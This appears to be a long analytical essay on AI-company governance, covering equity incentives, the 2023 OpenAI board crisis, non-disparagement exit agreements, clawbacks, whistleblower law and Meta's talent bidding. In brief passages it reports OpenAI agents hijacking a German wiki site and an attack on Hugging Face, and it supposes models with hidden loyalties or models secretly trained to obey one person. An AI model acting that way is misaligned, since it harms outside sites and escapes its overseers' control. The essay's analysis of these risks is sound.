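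Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Altman was both chief executive and a director of the nonprofit. Giving up shares may have cost him billions of dollars, but it let him vote on those decisions.

Investors found the arrangement odd because they usually want a founder to lose money when they do. In September 2024 OpenAI considered giving Altman 7% of the company, worth about $10.5 billion at the time, according to *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024). OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had discussed equity for Altman but no specific figure. A source told the magazine that investors were pushing for him to take equity and he was resisting. Altman argued that people who did not understand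 his wish to reach helpful AGI faster should not be investing.

In an interview recorded in September 2026, Altman said that turning down the shares had been a mistake and had become a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think the way he does. When asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said that he had once been very motivated by money but that there was nothing more he wanted to buy. He described his job at OpenAI as the most interesting and impactful in the world, and one in which he could leave a mark.

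That suggests more money would do little to change his behaviour, whether as a reward or as something to lose, which matters for the condition for deterrence. It is not an admission that he would break rules to gain power, since plenty of politicians and surgeons want an influential job and do it honestly.

Altman does have money in companies that deal with OpenAI. At the time of the trial, he held stakes of $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and about $25 million in the chipmaker Cerebras, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes evidence and arguments from Musk's side that Helion and Cerebras have made deals with OpenAI worth billions of dollars. Altman also has what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver"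 of exposure to OpenAI itself through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

These holdings create a conflict that Altman's lack of OpenAI shares makes slightly worse. Suppose a chief executive owns a fifth of a supplier, and his company overpays that supplier by $1 billion. He gains up to $200 million. If he also owned 7% of the company, he would lose $70 million through those shares, reducing his gain to at most $130 million. Altman's investments do not show that OpenAI overpaid anyone, and a contract with Helion could be good for both companies.

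Fiduciary duty works fairly well on this kind of conflict, where a chief executive might favour his own power company. Judges have long experience with executives who have their company buy from other firms they own. They can compare the price with what others charge and order the executive to return his profit. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general a conflict-of-interest policy and an audit committee made up only of independent directors. The law is much less prepared to deal with a chief executive who wants to decide how AGI behaves.

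Whether Altman's lack of shares makes him safer depends on what he might do. Shares would give him a reason to release a product early, or to help the company escape its overseers if that could make it more valuable, so in those cases it is better that he has none. Altman told Vanity Fair that if OpenAI missed its profit targets and its stock dropped, "Then it falls." Someone who would not lose much can say that more easily, and the mission requires accepting such a drop if safety and profit ever conflict.

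Taking control for himself is different, because shares would give him something to lose. Seven per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $60 billion at its $852 billion valuation. Suppose that his only other wealth was his $2.4 billion in Helion, Stripe and Cerebras, that control was worth $1 trillion to him, and that OpenAI could certainly take his shares if he failed. If he valued each doubling of his wealth equally (logarithmic utility), the threat of losing the shares would deter him from any attempt with less than a 54% chance of success. If he valued every dollar equally, that threshold would fall to about 6%. Without shares, it would be zero on either assumption, and only the law, his reputation and his conscience would deter him.

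The comparison overstates how much the shares would restrain a chief executive, because OpenAI could probably not take them all back. A chief executive with a 7% stake in the company would normally own most of that stake outright after a few years, and the board would have to win a dispute with him to cancel the rest. He might also value control at far more than $1 trillion. Altman's refusal of equity therefore removed a real conflict of interest in everyday decisions, along with a restraint on seizing control that might not have worked.

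It also made him harder to predict, which may be what he meant about trust. Investors can usually guess what a founder with $60 billion in a company will do, but they have to rely more on trust with someone who says he is there for the mission, the work, or something closer to power.

If Altman wants the most interesting and influential job in the world, as his answers suggest, losing that job would hurt him more than losing shares. The foundation can threaten him with dismissal because it can appoint company directors who will fire him. But the threat would deter him only if he expected the dismissal to last, and when OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, he was back in four days.

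## November 2023: OpenAI's staff, their shares and the board

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The others were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. By the following Tuesday night, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors had lost their seats.

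### Five days

The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he quit the company, as did several senior researchers. The directors had not consulted any investor, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday night Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and interim chief executive, told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Soon afterwards Microsoft said it was hiring Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues for a new AI unit, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten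 to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

On Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter to the board. The Star's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatories. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the text. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman three days earlier and still sat on the board.

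Investors also pressed the directors. Some venture capitalists explored legal action, and some investors considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to push the board into resigning. On Monday the directors were still prepared to test whether staff would leave. Late on Tuesday, before that was tested, they agreed to Altman's return, and only D'Angelo kept his seat on the board.

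### What an employee stood to lose

The dismissal came a few weeks before OpenAI's staff expected to sell some of their shares. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had agreed to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders, according to The Information. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive had invested early that year at a valuation of $29 billion, according to *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023). But nobody had wired the money for the new deal, and on the Monday Shontell wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (2023) that it was "as good as dead" without Altman.

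OpenAI did not publish how much stock a typical employee held. An equal split of $1 billion among 770 people would be about $1.3 million each. However, other investors could sell too, and early employees presumably had far more stock than recent ones. Suppose an engineer had $200,000 in savings and owned stock worth $1 million at the $29 billion valuation. At $86 billion, her stock would be worth almost $3 million, and she hoped to sell $1.3 million of it.

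If Altman came back and the sale went ahead, she would have $1.3 million in cash, before tax, and about $1.7 million in stock. If he stayed away and OpenAI fell to its earlier valuation, she would have $1 million of stock and no buyer. If the company fell apart, she would have only her savings, and her wealth would fall sixteenfold, from $3.2 million to $200,000. With logarithmic utility, that loss would hurt her more than losing $90 million out of $100 million would hurt the much richer researcher.

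The board acted in about the worst month it could have, because staff had not yet sold their shares. After the sale, a collapse would have taken the engineer from $3.2 million to $1.5 million, which would have been only about a quarter as bad for her as a collapse before it. Selling their shares makes staff harder for a company to restrain, but here it would also have given them less reason to override the board.

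The directors may have felt they couldn't wait. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three outside directors. In October 2025 he testified that he did not send it to Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. If the four of them had waited until December, word might well have leaked.

The sale resumed within a day or so of Altman's return. It closed in February 2024 at a valuation that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts at $80 billion.

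### Why they signed

Nearly everyone at OpenAI had a financial reason to want Altman back. Money may also have shaped the letter, since Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft it. One signature among hundreds could not change much, but if the engineer's raised the chance of saving the company by a tenth of a percentage point, it was worth about $3,000 to her. That was reason enough to sign, since signing had little downside for her. Her shares better explain a threat to resign than an actual resignation, because a mass departure would have destroyed the stock she wanted to protect, unless Microsoft replaced it.

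Sutskever denied that his equity influenced him. In the 2025 deposition, he said he was not concerned about losing it that weekend, though his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. At the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, he said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He had little to gain by saying he did it for the money, but his account is plausible because he had wanted to remove Altman and still wanted to keep OpenAI.

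Many employees were loyal to Altman, or at least wanted him to think so. On Saturday night most of them publicly backed him and Brockman. Many later posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered some of them with hearts. But a signature on the letter calling for his return is poor evidence of trust in him, because Sutskever and Murati both signed it. Sutskever's memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in it. In testimony played at the trial, she described Altman as "creating chaos" and at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

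The signatories said they signed because the board was incompetent. They complained that the directors had never provided written evidence, despite many requests for specific facts, and had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever testified that he remembered Toner saying something like this, only more directly. That view is defensible for a charity whose duty is to humanity and not to its subsidiary. But it was terrible for staff to hear it from people who had just fired their boss without explaining why, and even an employee with no shares could have signed for that reason.

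Colleagues also pressed one another to sign, though it is hard to tell how much. The Irish Times reported that staff had spent the weekend pushing Sutskever to change sides. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". By Monday night only 23 people had not signed, and Altman could easily have identified them if he returned. Former employees might have said more about this, but OpenAI's exit agreements, which came to light in 2024, discouraged them from criticising the company.

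Employees also feared that OpenAI would dissolve. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. The letter made this more likely. The engineer could carry on much as before if 50 of her colleagues left for Microsoft, but if 700 left, she would have worthless stock and almost nobody to work with, so she might as well go too. Each new signature therefore gave the remaining employees another reason to sign.

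This probably explains the 97% signing rate better than money or loyalty alone, because employees must have differed a lot in how much they owned and what they thought of Altman. Equity made the fear worse, since people would have lost their savings along with their jobs if the company collapsed. But someone who cared only about the research also had a reason to follow her colleagues. Nobody knows how many would have signed if OpenAI had paid them entirely in cash.

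### How shares came to constrain the board

McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018, she believed OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. In a narrow sense it did, because investors had no votes to remove her. The pressure reached her through the staff instead. The directors could appoint any chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for him. Equity helped to return Altman to office because it gave hundreds of employees a reason to care about the company's valuation, which they thought he protected.

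The board could not threaten to take pay away from 747 people at once, because firing them would have destroyed the company. The chance of punishment, d in the condition for deterrence, was therefore close to zero for anyone who signed along with everyone else. But the employees could destroy nearly everything the board controlled.

The three outside directors held no OpenAI equity, so they could make an unpopular decision without worrying about losing money. But the same arrangement left them without allies who would profit if they won. An employee who sided with the board would have risked her own savings for the mission.

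Microsoft made the employees' threat believable because it was ready to hire all of them. Otherwise they would have had to scatter among rivals, and some might have preferred to stay. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Although it had no vote, it could still set conditions for the board. People familiar with Microsoft's thinking told reporters that it would accept Altman's return if the directors resigned and OpenAI changed its governance so that nothing similar could happen again.

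*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses two ways to avoid giving staff this kind of power. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. That would not have helped OpenAI's board, because shares tied to safety also become worthless if the company collapses. The company could also pay scarce staff in cash, raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. Employees would then have had only their salaries to lose, which rivals were eager to pay in 2023. But according to the chapter, such bonds would probably not attract enough investors, and the sums that AI companies need have grown enormously since.

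The employees' victory also changed who oversaw the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Her team had studied, among other things, the danger of a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI. OpenAI dissolved the team about a year after Altman's return, though that may have had nothing to do with the new board.

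### Whether a better case would have won

The board might have prevailed if it had explained itself. Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single event. In one example, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman told the jury in 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

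If the directors had published that example on the Friday, staff could not have complained on the Monday that they had seen no evidence. Murati might have found it easier to support the decision in public, and some researchers would have listened to her and Sutskever. A hundred respected people refusing to sign early on could have stopped the letter from spreading, because each employee's decision depended on what the others were doing.

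However, the case was weaker than the directors thought. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati's account of several events without checking with the other people involved, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, which suggests that nobody had planned for a revolt. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Employees might have accepted a large financial loss to prevent a dangerous release, but probably not over whether Altman had been honest with the board.

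Even an excellent explanation from the board would not have saved the share sale, because Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return. With Microsoft still hiring, it would probably have persuaded only some of the staff to stay. The board might then have kept control of a smaller and much poorer OpenAI. Toner, at least, thought the mission could allow an even worse outcome, if Sutskever remembered her remark correctly. Sutskever also recalled that the directors spoke to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

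## Taking back equity: OpenAI's exit agreements and executive clawbacks

Nobody could credibly threaten to take shares from 747 OpenAI employees at once, but an employee who resigned alone was in a much weaker position. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them that if they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned.

### A promise in exchange for shares already earned

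*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the terms public on 17 May 2024. Vox, the news site that ran the report, published the documents behind it five days later.

To keep their vested shares, departing employees had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days. The exit papers also contained a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which had no end date and, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) note, covered even criticism based only on public facts. Employees could not tell anyone that the promise existed. In return they got only the shares, which Silicon Valley employees normally regard as no easier to take back than salary already paid.

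In practice, a departing employee might have much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another refused to sign the first version and sought a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his shares and instead told him he would be unable to sell them in future tender offers, which would have left him almost no way to sell them.

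The founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity allowed OpenAI to carry out both threats. They also let OpenAI reduce the vested shares of anyone it fired to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". Altman signed the documents in April 2023.

Altman apologised the day after Piper's report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature is evidence against his claim that he had not known, though chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading them closely. Fortune (2025) reported that a former employee later declared in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew.

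Soon after the apology, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers and released people who had already made it, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. It said it expected former staff to keep selling shares at the same price as everyone else, but it had not yet committed to letting critics into every sale.

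### How many people signed

The best-known refusal came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years of working on governance and safety there. In May he wrote that the shares he had given up were about 85% of his family's net worth. The press estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers.

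If those figures are right, the family had only about $300,000 to $350,000 besides the shares, so refusing meant risking a nearly sevenfold fall in wealth. With logarithmic utility, that loss would be about four-fifths as bad as losing $90 million would be for the researcher with $100 million. He took the risk to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", although he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. He still had to honour the confidentiality agreement signed when he joined. OpenAI's reversal let him keep the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

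Hardly anyone else is known to have refused. AIWI cites a LessWrong post estimating that more than 500 people may have signed. Vox found that most of the former employees gave in under pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which may be a slight exaggeration, since at least one of Vox's sources had resisted for a while.

That is a weaker lever than it looks, because many of these people gave up little by signing. An engineer who liked OpenAI and was leaving to start her own company, for example, gave up a right she had no plans to use. She would probably have signed for a few thousand dollars. The lever's real effect depends on how many people wanted to speak and kept quiet for the money, which nobody knows. The secrecy clause also made refusal look riskier than it was. A departing employee could not find out whether anyone had refused and kept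 their shares, and according to Altman the company had never carried out the threat.

OpenAI also knew exactly who had not signed, whereas a person who secretly trains a model to obey her might not be caught. The exit agreements are therefore good evidence that the fear of losing shares can keep ordinary staff quiet, but poor evidence that it would stop a plot. They also support the earlier worry that unsold shares discourage witnesses from speaking up.

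Some people still accept the loss. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. He left in September 2026, about ten weeks before the company's shares began trading.

Kokotajlo and a former colleague, Daniel Ziegler, then organised an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 people signed in June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise, to let staff report risks anonymously, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter gave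 few details of any actual danger, as one would expect from people still under confidentiality agreements.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind, used his name and kept his job. Google's shares are publicly traded, so its staff can sell vested stock without the company organising a sale. One person's choice can't show that this made the difference, but an employer has less to threaten staff with when it doesn't control whether they can sell their shares.

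### Clawbacks that protect other people

OpenAI's threat to take back equity protected the company from its former staff, whereas legislatures and regulators have usually designed clawbacks to protect outsiders from the people who run a company.

| Rule | Trigger | Who can lose pay | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers, until May 2024 | Refusing to sign, or breaking the promise later | Anyone who left | All vested shares, or the chance to sell them |
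| Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Misconduct that forces a company to correct its accounts | Chief executive and chief financial officer | A year of bonuses and share awards, plus profits from selling shares |
| SEC Rule 10D-1 | Corrected accounts, even if nobody is to blame | Current and former executive officers | Three years of excess performance pay |
| UK rules for banks | Misconduct, serious error or a failure of risk management | Senior staff and others who take large risks | Bonuses, for at least seven years after the award |

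Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, can require a chief executive to return pay even if someone else committed the misconduct. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sued the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto without accusing him of taking part in the company's fraud. He agreed to return $2.8 million. Only the SEC can bring such cases, and it has rarely done so.

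Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in 2022, gives the regulator less discretion. Stock exchanges must require every listed company to recover the extra pay that executives received because the original accounts were wrong. If a chief executive got a $10 million bonus for reaching a profit target, but the corrected profit would have earned her $6 million, the company must take back $4 million. The rule covers only pay that depends on a financial measure or the share price, so it excludes shares that vest simply because someone stays in the job.

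Neither Section 304 nor Rule 10D-1 applies to a broken safety commitment. If Anthropic's chief executive ordered staff to skip a promised test before releasing a model, and the model then helped someone attack a power grid, Anthropic's shares might collapse. But its past accounts would still be correct, so neither rule would require him to return any pay. The rules would apply only if the company had also hidden something that belonged in the accounts. They have applied to Anthropic only since it listed its shares, and they do not cover private companies such as OpenAI.

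The British rules are a better model because misconduct or a failure of risk management is enough to trigger a clawback. In 2018, Britain's financial regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and the bank took back £500,000 of his bonus. He kept his job, and the amount was small for a man in his position. But Barclays used the clawback to punish someone for threatening a whistleblower, whereas OpenAI had used the threat of one against potential whistleblowers.

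American boards can also write broader terms into their own contracts. After Wells Fargo admitted that staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission, its independent directors took roughly $135 million from two executives in 2016 and 2017. About four-fifths of that was unvested shares and unused options, which the bank could simply cancel. The directors acted after regulators had fined the bank and the case had become a national scandal.

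Evidence on whether clawbacks change behaviour comes mostly from accounting. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that American companies which had voluntarily adopted clawbacks later had to correct their accounts less often. In 2015 they found that managers did less to inflate profits through accounting estimates, but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a quarterly target. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. Similarly, the Indonesian officials gave jobs to their relatives once auditors were checking the money.

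These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so they may have been improving anyway. In a Bank of England laboratory experiment, participants took less risk when they could lose their bonuses later, though the effect was weaker if the bonus depended on reaching a performance target. None of these studies involved someone who wanted power more than the bonus.

### What a safety clawback would need

A company that wanted to use pay to enforce its safety commitments would first have to define a breach. Accounting rules already define when accounts are wrong, but people can disagree for years about whether a model was safe enough to release. A clawback clause would therefore work better if it named acts that an executive can recognise beforehand, such as releasing a model without a required test, hiding a result from the safety committee, or changing, without approval, whose instructions a model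 follows.

California law partly defines the kind of breach that could trigger a clawback. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking it. A contract could let a company take back an executive's shares for the same breach. But each company writes its own framework, and executives with $100 million at stake would have a strong reason to keep it vague.

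Someone other than the chief executive also has to decide whether a breach occurred. OpenAI's old documents gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" over vested shares, which a company can use against the person who complained. Independent directors, as at Wells Fargo, are an improvement if the chief executive cannot remove them. At SpaceX, Musk chooses most of the board, so only a court or a regulator could decide independently.

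Shares must stay subject to clawback long enough for a breach to be discovered. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after outside researchers revealed it. A hidden loyalty in a model could take years to find. The UK's seven-year clawback period might be long enough, but it may not deter someone who expects money to matter less by then.

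Finally, for forfeiture to deter an executive, he must still own the shares. Suppose he starts with $10 million outside the company, receives $20 million of shares a year and must hold each batch for five years. Ignoring taxes and changes in the share price, after five years he has $100 million locked up, and losing it would take about 91% of his wealth. After ten years he still has $100 million locked up, but he has sold another $100 million, so the same forfeiture would take slightly less than half. A fixed holding period therefore deters him less as his career goes on, as happened with Lehman's executives. The company could instead make him keep a fixed proportion of all the shares he has ever received, say half, until some years after he leaves. Many recruits would refuse such terms unless rivals imposed them too.

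A well-drafted clawback clause might deter an executive from skipping a test to meet a launch date. It would do much less to deter a takeover, because the executive might have to stand to lose billions. It would have no effect on a chief executive who has no shares.

The most serious objection is that a safety clawback would punish people who report failures. If the researcher finds that her team suppressed a test result, and the clause cancels the shares of everyone responsible, she could lose up to $90 million by reporting it. Executives would also have more reason to delay disclosures like the one about the German wiki. Accounting research offers some support for this objection. In an experiment Jonathan Pyzoha published in 2015, financial executives under a clawback were less willing to correct past accounts when more of their pay was at stake. Some of the fall in corrections that Chan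 and colleagues found may therefore reflect errors that nobody admitted.

The clause could protect anyone who reports a breach promptly, including someone who took part in it, and give her some of the cancelled shares. If her report led the company to cancel $200 million of executives' shares and the share price fell by 20%, she would lose $18 million on her own stock, but a tenth of the cancelled shares would be worth $16 million at the new price. The SEC already pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Rewards this big would attract some false accusations, so the clause would depend even more on a judge both sides trust.

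### What the law does for someone who speaks up

Under American law, the researcher's protection depends mainly on what she reports and to whom. California already protects an employee from dismissal if she tells the government or her own managers about a violation of the law. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says he knows of no law that protects someone who takes the information to a private outside group, and that the law probably shouldn't protect them.

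SB 53 adds protection for warnings about dangers that may not be illegal. It covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The danger must be catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Staff can also report violations of SB 53, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

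Jacob Hilton, who signed the 2024 open letter, told TIME that SB 53's threshold leaves out smaller but still serious harms. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for instance, killed nobody, so an employee who had warned the state about that danger might have struggled to show that it met the definition. A researcher who trains models but has no responsibility for safety would not get SB 53's protection, though she could still report her employer for breaking its framework, as a violation of state law.

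A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 involved the kind of disclosure that these laws don't cover. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, but gave no details, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang said she was fired over access to an executive's email that she had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

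Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. But the firings could make colleagues more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds. A fired employee also loses her unvested shares, even without a clawback clause.

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives staff of listed companies some federal protection if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed. It covers reports of a safety problem only if the company misled investors about the problem, for example by claiming to have run a test that it had skipped.

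In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Companies could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report or force the dispute into private arbitration. By June 2026 the bill had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

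The bill might not have settled Kokotajlo's problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that its text does not say whether taking back equity counts as retaliation, and they suggest adding one sentence to say that it does. They also describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled, and note that a court might treat the value of a private company's shares as speculative. Suppose the researcher earns $500,000 a year, half of her $90 million of shares have not vested, and she wins her case two years after the company fires her. The bill would give her double back pay, or $2 million, but her lost shares would be worth $45 million. She could also ask for her job back and for other damages, but she would have to risk her savings without knowing whether a court would compensate her for the shares.

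Until Congress acts, staff also depend on what their employers promise. Anthropic once used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation and a way to take reports to the board.

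In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero. OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whole whistleblowing policy, but AIWI warned that the policy's protections against retaliation might not be legally binding. A company could remove that doubt by writing the protections into its share agreements, which at OpenAI once contained the threat to take back equity.

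## The bidding for researchers and those who turned it down

Losing shares is less of a threat when a rival company will replace them. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began recruiting researchers from other companies for a new superintelligence laboratory. He visited some candidates at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup. His offers included large cash bonuses and payment for the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

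### What Meta offered, and who accepted

Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees $100 million, and boasted that nobody important had accepted. Fortune (2025) reported that people began to leave within days. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that Meta hired eight OpenAI researchers in two weeks, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the hiring to a burglary in a memo to staff. Meta also recruited the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

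The largest packages reportedly reached $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some people. Fortune describes them as a mix of salary, signing bonus and shares, which often vested immediately. Most offers were much smaller. Two sources told Newcomer of offers from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year, largely in stock.

Meta disputed the biggest numbers. Its spokesman called the reports of $300 million packages false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that $100 million was the total pay of a few leaders, not a signing bonus. But Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making very large offers, and called them cheap compared with the value such people create.

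Some people turned down even larger offers. Meta approached several employees of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up of about 50 people run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The offers ranged from $200 million to over $1 billion, and at first nobody accepted, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). Meta replied that it had made offers to only a handful of people there.

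Andrew Tulloch, one of the start-up's co-founders, received the most famous offer. He had worked at Meta for 11 years before joining OpenAI in 2023. The Wall Street Journal, which Boss Hunting quotes, reported that his package could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if he earned top bonuses and Meta's stock did extraordinarily well. Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous".

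Tulloch refused, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum. He left in September 2026, after less than a year. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* relays a report that he was going to Anthropic, a move neither company had confirmed. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had waited to leave until Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse. He may have wanted to finish his work on it, or a payment may have depended on his staying until the launch.

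Other colleagues followed him to Meta. According to TNW, five founding members of Thinking Machines moved there in the spring of 2026. Luke Metz, another co-founder, went back to OpenAI first and then joined Meta in August, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). The start-up's united refusal was therefore a poor predictor of what the same people would do a year later.

Money did not stop researchers from leaving Meta either. In one year it hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures from the data firm People in AI cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026). These totals don't show how many of those who left were expensive recruits or how many Meta had wanted to keep.

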